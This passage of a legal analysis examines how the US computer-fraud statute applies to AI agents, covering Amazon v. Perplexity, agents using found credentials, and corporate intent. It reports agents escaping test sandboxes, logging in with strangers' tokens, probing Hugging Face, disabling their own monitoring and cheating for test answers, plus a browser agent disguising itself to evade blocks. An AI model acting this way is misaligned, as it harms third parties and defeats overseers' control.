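Written instructions might close the gap, but the law here is unsettled. The Third Circuit rejected workplace policies as gates only for current employees, and an AI agent's operator is more often a contractor or a vendor. In *Eddings*, the same court expressly left room for a contract that ends permission at a stated point. It also suggested that a single email might be enough to withdraw permission, even while the login still works. A credential owner could therefore limit the agent to certain records by contract and revoke its permission in writing at the first sign of trouble. Whether the contract term would count under the CFAA is the question in footnote 8. The revocation email is more likely to count, but it can only affect what the agent does afterwards.

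The courts also haven't settled what happens when the user willingly supplies the login but the platform objects. In Amazon's suit over Perplexity's shopping agent, the district court thought Amazon was likely to win despite the customers' consent. The Ninth Circuit vacated the district court's injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026), but on the separate question of who had accessed Amazon's computers.

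## Whose access it is: the agent, its user or its developer

The basic CFAA offense applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission. When a person types in a password, that person is clearly the one accessing the computer. But when one company's software logs in to another company's website for a customer, it could be either the software company or the customer. The Ninth Circuit has decided two such cases, ten years apart, holding the software company liable in the first and siding with the software company in the second. The difference between those cases is the best available guide to whose login it is when an agent uses a credential it found.

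### Power Ventures and its willing users

Power, the defendant in *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc.* (2016), ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. Its users willingly let it into their Facebook accounts. Power ran a promotion that rewarded users for bringing in friends, and its software caused invitations to go out to those friends through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet addresses, but Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

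Judge Graber wrote that Power at first had implied permission from Facebook. The users had agreed to take part, much as someone might let a friend log on to their email, and Power could reasonably have thought that was enough. After Facebook's cease-and-desist letter, Power needed Facebook's permission as well as the users', and it had only the users'. The court compared Power to a man who wants to borrow a friend's jewelry from a safe deposit box. The friend's consent is enough until the man arrives at the bank with a shotgun and the bank bans him. After that, he can't go back in on the friend's consent alone.

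The court limited its ruling by holding that breaking a website's terms of use does not violate the CFAA without something more, such as an explicit refusal. Lawyers who wanted a narrow statute disliked the decision. When Power Ventures (2017) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, its petition cited Orin Kerr, who had written in a Washington Post headline that visiting a website after being told not to is now a federal crime. The justices declined to hear the case that October (Robertson and Romeo, 2017, *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects CFAA Appeal by Power Ventures against Facebook*).

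The 2016 opinion is almost entirely about authorization. The judges assumed that Power, not its users, had accessed Facebook's computers. A decade later, an AI company contested that point in its own case and won.

### Comet and the March injunction

Perplexity, an AI startup, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. According to the facts set out in the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step and send back instructions for the Assistant to carry out in the browser. If the user has an Amazon account, the Assistant can work inside it, using the saved addresses and payment details. The login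 is a supplied credential, since the user has signed in or stored the password and wants the agent to shop.

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it didn't want the Comet Assistant on its site, both before Comet came out and after launch. Browsers normally send each website a short label, the user-agent string, that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to send one that would reveal an AI agent, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon alleges in its complaint that Comet falsely identified itself as Google Chrome, and calls the conduct a digital trespass, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*. Amazon identified and blocked the Assistant for a while, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the label to get around the block.

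Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and on March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a lawsuit is under way. At the hearing, she had called it a close question. She found that Perplexity's agent, Comet, entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, and that the time Amazon's staff spent on tools to detect and block it was worth far more than the required $5,000. She ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon's store and, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, to destroy the data Comet had collected.

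The platform won, which follows easily from *Power Ventures*, because it had refused access even though the users had allowed it. McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, a guest post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, thought that people who knew the CFAA would have expected this outcome, but he called the order "a shockingly poor effort" to deal with the new technology. The order never took effect. On March 17, the day the ban was due to begin, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court had put it on hold.

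### The August decision, step by step

At the argument in June, the judges seemed unsure how to describe what Comet does. Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. He also said that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. On August 4, the panel vacated the injunction in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith, holding that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers.

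The court first considered who is capable of access. In federal criminal law, "whoever" covers individuals, companies and other organizations, and the Assistant is none of these. However advanced it may be, Smith wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." The court therefore had to decide whether Perplexity or the user had accessed Amazon.

The court took its definition of access from *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court described it as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. To determine which computers had been in contact, the court then relied on a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and several allies, including the maker of the Firefox browser. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) explained that only the browser communicates with Amazon's server. The Assistant looks at the page once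 the browser has displayed it on the user's machine. Perplexity's servers receive information about that page and send back instructions, but they never contact Amazon.

Because a company can access a computer by using a tool, the court also asked whether Perplexity was using the Assistant to access Amazon. It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but those activities "by themselves" did not amount to access.

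Finally, the court turned to the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule also applies in civil CFAA cases. Smith worried that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, the customers who let it do so might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime. He doubted that Congress meant to make people criminals for using a shopping assistant.

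The weak step in the opinion is the one about tools. It is fairly clear that the Assistant is not a person and that Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's, but neither fact shows who was using the Assistant. The user set the task, while Perplexity's servers sent the instructions for navigating the site. The opinion contains little reasoning on why the user's role outweighs Perplexity's, and it seems to rest mainly on the rule of lenity.

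The panel also distinguished its own precedent, *Power Ventures*, mainly because the earlier court had assumed access without discussing it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) gives the more concrete reason that Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform without first passing through a user's machine. Perplexity had relied on a trial court decision about BrandTotal, whose browser extension logged data that Facebook had already sent to its users. The panel didn't find that case a close match either, since the Assistant clicks through pages as well as collecting data.

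Amazon lost under California's computer crime law for the same reason, but the reasoning is harder to accept here. That statute also punishes a person who causes a computer to be accessed without permission, and it defines access broadly enough to include causing input to a computer. A server that tells a browser what to click seems to cause such input. The panel conceded that the state's definition might be broader, but held that the statute still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

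### What the court left open, and what has happened since

The panel decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so it never reached the question of authorization, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) also observes. *Power Ventures* is therefore still good law, and its conflict between a willing user and an unwilling platform is still unresolved for AI agents. The court also declined to say which costs count as loss. It did not consider Amazon's separate claim under the CFAA's fraud provision, on which Judge Chesney had not ruled, or address whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service.

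The most important limit on the ruling is that the court expressly did not decide whether, on other facts, Perplexity "may exercise control over the Assistant in such a way" as to enter Amazon's servers itself. The appeal was also over a preliminary injunction, so the panel judged only who would probably win.

In August Amazon asked for a rehearing before eleven of the court's judges. It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that the ruling would "occupy the field" in an area with little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court denied the request on September 10. The case is back with Judge Chesney, who does not appear to have issued a new ruling as of early December 2026.

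### The dispute over who controls the door

Amazon's petition contains the best argument against the ruling. A user may ask Perplexity's system to "order paper towels" without naming a shop. The system then selects Amazon, presents the user's stored credentials and clicks through the secured pages. Amazon concluded that "the user never chose to visit the Amazon store", so the user cannot have accessed it. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, backed the petition. It argued that the ruling leaves great uncertainty about when an AI agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, and that the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

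On the facts of the paper towels, Amazon seems to me to be right that the user didn't pick the store.

 

Amazon had less evidence for its broader argument that website owners must be able to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems. Only one of its examples of security risks involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Amazon also launched its own AI agent products in 2025, so it has commercial as well as security reasons to keep a rival's agent out.

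EFF welcomed the decision, arguing that users operate the browser and are therefore the ones accessing the site, and that a company should not face a hacking claim for writing a tool a platform dislikes. EFF gives legal advice to programmers and says that even those who only build new ways to reach a website often raise fears of the CFAA. The Knight Institute at Columbia University, which filed a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, was concerned about journalists and researchers who study platforms with scrapers and browser extensions, many of which depend on volunteers sharing access to their accounts. If a platform's refusal were enough to make this work a crime, the platform could decide who investigates it.

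McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, is pleased that the court remembered the rule of lenity, which he thinks judges in CFAA cases tend to forget. He thinks the new precedent is better than the one it replaced, but notes that it does not overrule *Power Ventures* and that Perplexity may still face other claims.

In comments he added to that post, Goldman was less sure that the answer would last. He compared the case with two older ones. In *Cablevision*, customers used a remote video recorder run by a cable company, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket brokers with software for grabbing scarce tickets and, as Goldman understands the murky facts, relayed their requests through internet addresses associated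 with it. Goldman infers that a provider which does enough for its users becomes the legal actor at some "undefined and currently invisible line". He expects inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits until courts find it.

A court that reached authorization could also take a middle course and presume that an agent has permission whenever an account holder sends it into her own account. One argument for this is that most platforms have never told a particular user anything about agents, and she can't be expected to study the terms of every site her agent visits. The access in *Power Ventures* also began with implied permission. The court would then have to decide what defeats the presumption, and both obvious answers have problems. If a clear refusal from the platform were enough, Perplexity would have lost, because Amazon had refused more than once. If only a technical barrier were enough,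 an agent could get past it by disguising itself as an ordinary browser. Neither version would help an agent that uses a stranger's token, because the presumption depends on the account holder's consent, which the stranger has not given.

### A found credential on the user's own computer

Comet worked in accounts whose owners had asked it to. Suppose a man tells the agent on his laptop to download a report from a subscription website. The agent reaches a login page, searches his files, and finds a former client's password in a spreadsheet the client once sent him. It logs in as the client and gets the report. As with Comet, the man's browser contacts the website, while the developer's servers only receive screenshots and send instructions. If a court applies the August reasoning strictly, the man accessed his former client's account and the developer accessed nothing.

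This protects the developer but leaves its customer arguing that he didn't intend the login, because the client never gave him permission. That is an odd result from an opinion whose judges were worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, treating the user as the one who made the access seemed harmless because he was entering his own account, but here it would make the customer the only suspect.

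The argument that the user accessed the account is also weaker here than it is for the Amazon shopper buying paper towels. The shopper wanted to buy something, and the stored credentials were his. The man with the laptop chose neither the account nor the password. A court could use the reservation about control to hold that the developer accessed the account through its servers, since they selected the password without anyone asking them to. But the rule of lenity protects developers as much as users, and a court may well prefer to find that neither intentionally accessed the account. The website and the client would then have no basic CFAA claim against anyone.

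By the same reasoning, the PocketOS deletion looks even less like hacking. If Cursor's agent was running on PocketOS's own machines, the access was probably PocketOS's, not Cursor's or Anthropic's.

### Agents that run on the company's servers

Many agents don't run on the user's computer. The user types a request into a phone, and a server in a data center opens the website, sends the credential and reads what comes back. The company's own machine is then in contact with the platform, so the fact that helped Perplexity most is missing. Cooley warns that agents carry more risk when they don't use the user's computer as a relay. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit. Ropes & Gray expects that a system without the user's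 device in the middle "may yield a different result."

Still, owning the machine can't be decisive. A hacker who rents a server from a cloud company breaks in from that company's hardware, and it would be strange to call the cloud company the intruder. The machine's location is useful mainly as evidence of who controls what it does. With a hosted agent, the company that runs it controls the software and the instructions, while the user controls only the request. If the agent finds a stranger's token unknown to the user, the company looks much more like the one who gained access than the user does.

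That company need not be the lab. A vendor may host the agent and pay a lab for the use of its model. The lab's servers then receive text and send text back, as Perplexity's did, while the vendor's machines contact the platform. A business that runs an agent for its own purposes on servers it rents is both user and host, so the access is most naturally its own. In both arrangements, the August reasoning tends to protect the lab, even though the lab trained the model whose output led the agent to try the token.

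This is somewhat arbitrary, because when an agent sends the same token to the same account and does the same damage, who made the access depends on whether the request left from a laptop or a data center. Companies can also choose the arrangement that suits them, as Wilson Sonsini's advice implies. A developer that moves the last step onto the customer's machine may also shift the legal risk to the customer, and few customers would notice. Courts could use the reservation about control to prevent this, but none has yet done so for an AI agent.

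### Labs that test their own agents

OpenAI was the operator in its own tests and had no customer. It asked for the work, controlled the agent and ran it on its own servers, so a court looking at any of these factors would arrive at OpenAI. If an agent is only a tool, the logins with Hugging Face users' tokens were most naturally OpenAI's access. The same goes for Anthropic when Claude used a security company's leaked credentials.

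The argument that won the case for Perplexity is a poor one for a lab that is its own user. Perplexity told the court that its Assistant "is mere computer software" with no intent apart from what the user directs. A lab that makes this argument can hardly also blame the agent for acting on its own.

OpenAI could try a version of Perplexity's point about connections, because its agents sometimes contacted Hugging Face from an application they had taken over from a Modal Labs customer, not from OpenAI's machines. Read very literally, the August opinion might suggest that the customer accessed Hugging Face. No court is likely to accept this, because Perplexity's users had installed Comet and told it what to do, whereas the Modal customer had only left an application open. The judges in *Power Ventures* also wrote that enlisting a third party to help with the access is no excuse once a platform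 has revoked permission. Using a third party's computer without asking, as OpenAI's agents did, is surely worse.

A lab might also argue that it stopped being the user once the agents left the task, because nobody had told them to go to Hugging Face. A 1991 ruling weighs against that argument. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, had spread across the early internet. It got into some machines by guessing passwords. Morris had not picked those machines individually, and the worm spread much further than he intended, but the court treated its entries as his access. Morris did intend his program to get into other people's computers, though, while OpenAI says it meant its agents to stay offline. OpenAI's defense would have to rest on that difference.

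## Whose intent counts when no person chose the login

Whether that difference is enough depends mostly on the word "intentionally" in the basic CFAA offense. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents inside Hugging Face. If a court treats an agent as a tool, the agent's login may count as the company's own act, but a tool has no intent to attribute to the company. The intent has to come from a person, either someone at the company who built, configured or watched the agent, or the operator who gave it the task.

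### What each offense requires

Criminal law distinguishes several states of mind. Roughly, a person intends a result if they aim to bring it about, and knows of it if they are aware that it is happening or practically certain that it will. They are reckless if they see a serious risk and take it anyway, and negligent if they should have seen the risk but didn't. Congress used intent, knowledge and recklessness in the parts of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a) that could apply to a found credential.

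| Offense in § 1030(a) | State of mind the government must prove | What it need not prove |
|---|---|---|
| (2) Obtaining information | Intentional access, without authorization or beyond it | Any wish to do harm or make money |
| (4) Computer fraud | Knowing access, with intent to defraud | Any wish to damage the computer |
| (5)(A) Sending harmful code or commands | Knowing transmission, and intentional damage | Access |
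| (5)(B) Reckless damage | Intentional access without authorization, and recklessness about the damage | Any wish to cause the damage |
| (5)(C) Damage and loss | Intentional access without authorization | Any state of mind about the damage |
| (6) Trafficking in passwords | Knowing transfer, with intent to defraud | That anyone logged in |

Most people would accuse a lab of recklessness, but under (5)(B) recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must be intentional. The official text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then recklessly causes damage. A lab that took a foolish risk that its agents might get out was reckless about the access, and nothing in § 1030(a) makes that a crime.

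Damage is a further obstacle, because the CFAA defines it as impairing data or systems or making them unavailable, and the July agents mostly read and copied. But they also changed a private repository and put files into other people's accounts, which a prosecutor could cite as damage.

The password-trafficking offense fits poorly with the agent that posted 14 Hugging Face tokens to a message board, although it seems to describe what the agent did. Trafficking means passing something to another person, and the board's readers were other OpenAI agents. If agents are tools, OpenAI was passing the tokens to itself. Intent to defraud fits just as poorly, because the agents were trying to get the answers to a test and were cheating OpenAI.

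Courts have rarely dealt with a defendant who did not know that an entry was taking place. Kerr noted in an early article on unauthorized access that defendants had challenged the required state of mind only under statutes that also required damage. They admitted knowing that they had no permission to enter but denied intending any harm. In *United States v. Sablan* (1996), for example, a bank employee who had lost her job used an old password to get back into the bank's computer. She argued that the government had to prove she intended to cause damage, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed.

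### Robert Morris and his worm

The nearest precedent on software that logs in by itself is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). In the fall of 1988, Robert Morris, a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell, released a worm to show how poor the security on computer networks was.

Morris gave the worm four ways to get into a computer. Two used bugs, one in the program that moved email between machines and one in a program that gave out limited information about another computer's users. The third used a feature called trusted hosts, which let a user of one machine into another without a password. The fourth was rapid password guessing. When a guess was right, the worm could do whatever the account's owner could do, much as an agent can with a stranger's token.

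Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed, so it checked whether each computer already had a copy and moved on if the computer reported one. Since an administrator could set a machine to report a copy falsely, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. The worm checked computers far more often than he expected. On November 2 he released it from a computer at MIT, to hide the connection with Cornell, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research centers were soon crashing. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Cleaning up cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

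At the time, the relevant offense applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes losses of at least $1,000. Morris argued on appeal that "intentionally" covered the losses too, and that he had never meant to crash anything. He had some support, since a member of the House committee behind the law had described the crime as "malicious damage". But in the 1984 version, Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, and in 1986 it changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only once, next to "accesses". The court therefore ruled against Morris, concluding that the government had to prove only that he intended the access.

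Morris also argued that because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, he had at most gone beyond his permission. The judges replied that he had built the worm to reach computers where he had no account, partly by guessing other people's passwords.

*Morris* would help a prosecutor who had already proved intentional access, because a lab could not then defend itself by arguing that its agents did more harm than anyone expected. The case is of little help in proving that the access was intentional. Apart from its speed, the worm worked as Morris had designed it, whereas the agents reached Hugging Face because OpenAI's design, however poor, failed.

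The opinion also recounts legislative history that could help a lab's defense. When Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the basic offense, the Senate committee explained that it wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, because it worried about punishing people who stumble into someone else's files. The senators were surely thinking of a person at a terminal, but OpenAI's critics accuse it of conduct that could also fairly be called careless.

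Cohen and colleagues read *Morris* more favorably to prosecutors. They pair it with *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal court in Georgia let a claim go forward over a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a vehicle. They think the two cases support a CFAA theory against a lab, particularly one that switches off a model's safeguards, tells it to exploit flaws and leaves it some connection to the outside. Such a lab may well have been reckless. But neither case involved a defendant who meant its software to stay where it was, since Porsche meant to send the update to the car and Morris meant the worm to spread.

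OpenAI's intent to have its agents break into test machines in ExploitGym probably does not count as intent to break into other people's computers. A prosecutor might argue that it does and that the agents merely chose the wrong target, since criminal law sometimes carries intent over from one target to another, as when a gunman aims at one person and hits someone else. But the gunman was already committing a crime, while OpenAI was entitled to have its own test machines attacked. Its position is closer to that of a shooting range owner when bullets go over the wall. The argument also would not cover the logins of May 2026, which came from a training run and unrelated research.

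### The Justice Department's charging rule

Federal prosecutors must also follow *9-48.000*, the CFAA section of the Justice Department's manual, which the department updated in May 2022. Under this policy, they will charge someone with access without authorization only if nobody with the power to give permission had given it, the defendant knew at the time of access the facts that made it unauthorized, and prosecution would serve the department's goals of protecting privacy and security.

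The manual lists ways to prove such knowledge, including technology meant to keep people out (even if it failed), a clear message telling the defendant to stay away, and the defendant's own words or behavior. That knowledge is rarely difficult to prove against a person who pastes a stranger's token into a command, since the token is usually labeled with its owner's name or sits in the owner's file. An employee who learned weeks afterwards that an agent had done the same thing did not know the relevant facts at the time, so under the policy there is no case against that employee.

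The policy also tells prosecutors to decline a case if the defendant was doing good-faith security research. That means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems safer. Testing a model's hacking skills is security research in the everyday sense, but OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face for test answers and had no plan to fix anything there. OpenAI could also hardly claim the exemption without conceding that it intended the access, which it denies.

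The department's policy gives defendants no rights, and the department can change it at any time. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs. Hugging Face could sue under the CFAA without the department's approval, but it would still have to show that OpenAI's access was more likely than not intentional.

### How a company comes to intend something

A company has no mind of its own, so American courts look to its people to determine what it intended or knew. They do this in three ways, and OpenAI's case is difficult under each.

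Courts ordinarily attribute criminal intent to a company through one employee. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a case about illegal rebates to sugar shippers, a company has been criminally liable for what an employee does within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the looming problem of criminal scienter* stresses that this liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees" and that AI has no intent in the sense criminal law uses. OpenAI's staff acted on purpose when they wrote the tasks, switched off the safeguards and started the runs, but on the public record none of them meant to enter Hugging Face.

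That could change if somebody was watching. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, called it "reckless" that OpenAI did not take more drastic action once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Suppose a researcher saw on July 11 that agents were using Hugging Face's credentials, could have stopped them, and let the test run on to protect its results. That researcher would be a specific employee who knew the facts, was acting for the company, and kept supplying the computing power for each further login. The defense would be that the researcher had only failed to stop something, which criminal law seldom punishes, but a jury might see letting the test run as a choice to continue. A researcher who noticed at once but took too long to find a way to stop the agents would be in a much better position. So the timestamps on internal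 messages may matter more than anything in OpenAI's published account.

Courts can also add up what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing the teller several smaller checks at once, and the bank did not file the reports federal law requires for large withdrawals. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been wary. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused to let the government prove a contractor's guilty knowledge this way in a civil fraud case, fearing that a company would become liable for something no individual in it had known about.

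OpenAI looks most exposed under this second approach. One of its teams had watched agents get onto the internet without permission in late May, and other staff knew that the July test would run without safeguards. Independent investigators found that the agents probed Hugging Face for weeks before the July breach and sent it malformed files through two users' accounts, according to The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026). California, which sued the company in November, alleges that OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but has publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It matters how many of these incidents came before July 9, because later ones can't show what anyone knew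 that week.

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, a court can treat a person who took care not to find out a fact as if he had known it. The Supreme Court described the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. The person must believe that the fact is very probably true and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Poor monitoring alone doesn't qualify. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained to OpenAI that it seemingly failed to detect the July attack as it happened, which is damning as a matter of security but tends to help the company on intent. A manager who turned off the alerts because they kept reporting break-ins would come closer to willful blindness. OpenAI did disclose in October that agents used inside the company had been able to disable their own monitoring, but that was not the staff's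 choice.

Even if a prosecutor won every argument about pooled knowledge and willful blindness, those doctrines would prove only knowledge, and the basic offense requires intention. Congress chose the stricter word with some care in 1986. The Justice Department asks only that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, but the access itself must still be intentional. A bold prosecutor could argue that a company that is practically certain its agents will enter other people's systems, and runs them anyway, intends the entries. Nobody has shown that OpenAI was practically certain its agents would do this.

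These doctrines may work better against ordinary operators than against labs. If a freelancer tells a coding agent to get a client's website working tonight with any login it can find, he hasn't picked a token, but he has ordered an unauthorized login in advance, and it seems right to say that he intended it. An operator comes close to willful blindness if he has already seen his agent use a colleague's token and then turns off the setting that asks for his approval before each command. An operator who leaves the setting on and approves a command containing a stranger's token knows whatever the screen showed him, and there is probably a record of it. The man with the laptop in the earlier example, who asked for a report and never saw the client's password, has the best defense of the four.

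### The lawyers' disagreement

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in late September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published accounts of the Hugging Face incident, the result "would read like a criminal indictment" that included the defendant's own confession. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reported the remark and interviewed several other lawyers about it.

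Few would dispute Ohm's substitution of a human employee for the agent. Alston & Bird likewise wrote that the same conduct by a human would certainly be a crime. But the substitution adds the intent that is missing from the real case, because a court can attribute an employee's intentions to the company, while no court has recognized any intentions in an agent. Ohm's comparison shows that the law treats a company very differently depending on whether it does a job with staff or with software. That is a good reason to change the law, but it doesn't by itself show that OpenAI broke it. Even if an employee had done it, OpenAI might argue that a worker who hacks a stranger to cheat on a company test isn't working for the company's benefit. Courts read that requirement loosely, so the argument would probably fail.

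Leonard Bailey used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section and helped write the policy on good-faith research. He told Johnson that he would not turn to a CFAA charge under the present statute. He also doubted that a new statute would help much, because computer crime laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. He seems to be right about the present statute, at least on the facts now public. His doubt about a new one is less convincing, because Congress could make it a crime to recklessly let software enter other people's computers, and the law would not have to mention AI.

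Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer at the firm Rimon, argues that the first company to lose control of an agent could honestly say it hadn't known this could happen. After a second, third or fourth incident, he thinks no company can say so, and the next incident is at least "knowing". OpenAI's response to California's lawsuit may support his argument. Its spokesman said that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

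Kajunju's argument has two difficulties. First, a lab can know that agents sometimes break into systems without knowing that this agent is breaking into this system, just as a trucking company knows that some of its drivers will speed without knowing of any particular offense. Second, the argument mostly affects future cases. Anthropic found the three intrusions it disclosed in July by searching old records after OpenAI's announcement, so they had happened before the industry was warned. A lab that repeated OpenAI's July setup today would find it much harder to plead ignorance, but prosecutors could more easily prove recklessness than knowledge, and the CFAA does not punish reckless access.

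Much of the public argument concerns carelessness. In the Associated Press' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the labs to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. California's attorney general called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the published incidents have put such harm within what anyone deploying an agent "knows or ought to know". These are good arguments for negligence, the basis of many civil claims. A hacking prosecution needs more, because a person who only ought to have known about a risk didn't actually know about it.

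Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Since agents now test that assumption, he suggests Congress may need to act. His view fits the statute's wording and the history in *Morris* better than Ohm's or Kajunju's. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, raises a similar problem from computer science. He asks whose intentions an agent carries and warns that a decision may not be traceable to any particular human. He would still hold the agent's owner ultimately responsible, which is a sensible rule for compensation but a harsh one for prison sentences. Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed a bill on liability for break-ins by AI agents.

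### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, five weeks before the July intrusion began, President Trump signed an order on AI and security, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In section 4 he directed the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA and the laws against identity fraud and wire fraud against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The section also covers people who use AI agents to get data unlawfully, if someone then uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

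Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face "exposure that did not exist just a few months ago." That overstates what an executive order can do. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to bring first, but only Congress can create a federal crime or loosen its mental element, and the order covers only access that is already illegal. The order's verbs, "utilizes" and "employing", also describe a person using an agent as a tool. Section 4 is headed "Protection Against Criminal Actors", and elsewhere the order treats the labs as partners. Under a voluntary scheme, they are to share advanced models with the government before release, and the President expressly ruled out reading the section on that scheme as a license requirement.

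The order therefore matters most for the freelancer who tells his agent to use any login it can find, and for criminals who deliberately set agents loose. It adds little against a lab, except that a prosecutor may look at the case sooner. Cohen and colleagues' advice is still sound. They suggest that companies record each decision to relax a safeguard, who approved it, and what containment they relied on, because a documented assessment can be a good defense to a charge of recklessness. A jury could also learn from that record exactly which employee knew what.

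### Investigations since July

Hugging Face called law enforcement when it noticed the intrusion, days before OpenAI came forward, according to the legal news site Above the Law. Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment that week. By late September the FBI had still announced no investigation. As of early December 2026, no American prosecutor appears to have charged any company or person over the agents' logins. Prosecutors still have time, since the general limit for federal crimes is five years.

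FBI Director Kash Patel told Hawley at a September hearing that the bureau should go after people who create models intending to commit a crime, according to the Associated Press report. This test is narrower than the CFAA's, which requires only that the access be intentional and unauthorized, and it would exclude every lab incident disclosed so far. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised more generally to investigate if "anyone associated with AI violates criminal law".

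Congress has been asking questions instead. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive 16 questions and that Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote separately on September 9 about earlier containment failures. Blumenthal's question matters more for a criminal case, because the answer would show what the company had already seen when it started the July test.

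The states have gone furthest, but with civil powers. Alabama issued its subpoena under its consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including the notes its agent had left for itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). The Florida Attorney General's Office has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, but it concerns a gunman's conversations with ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University, not hacking.

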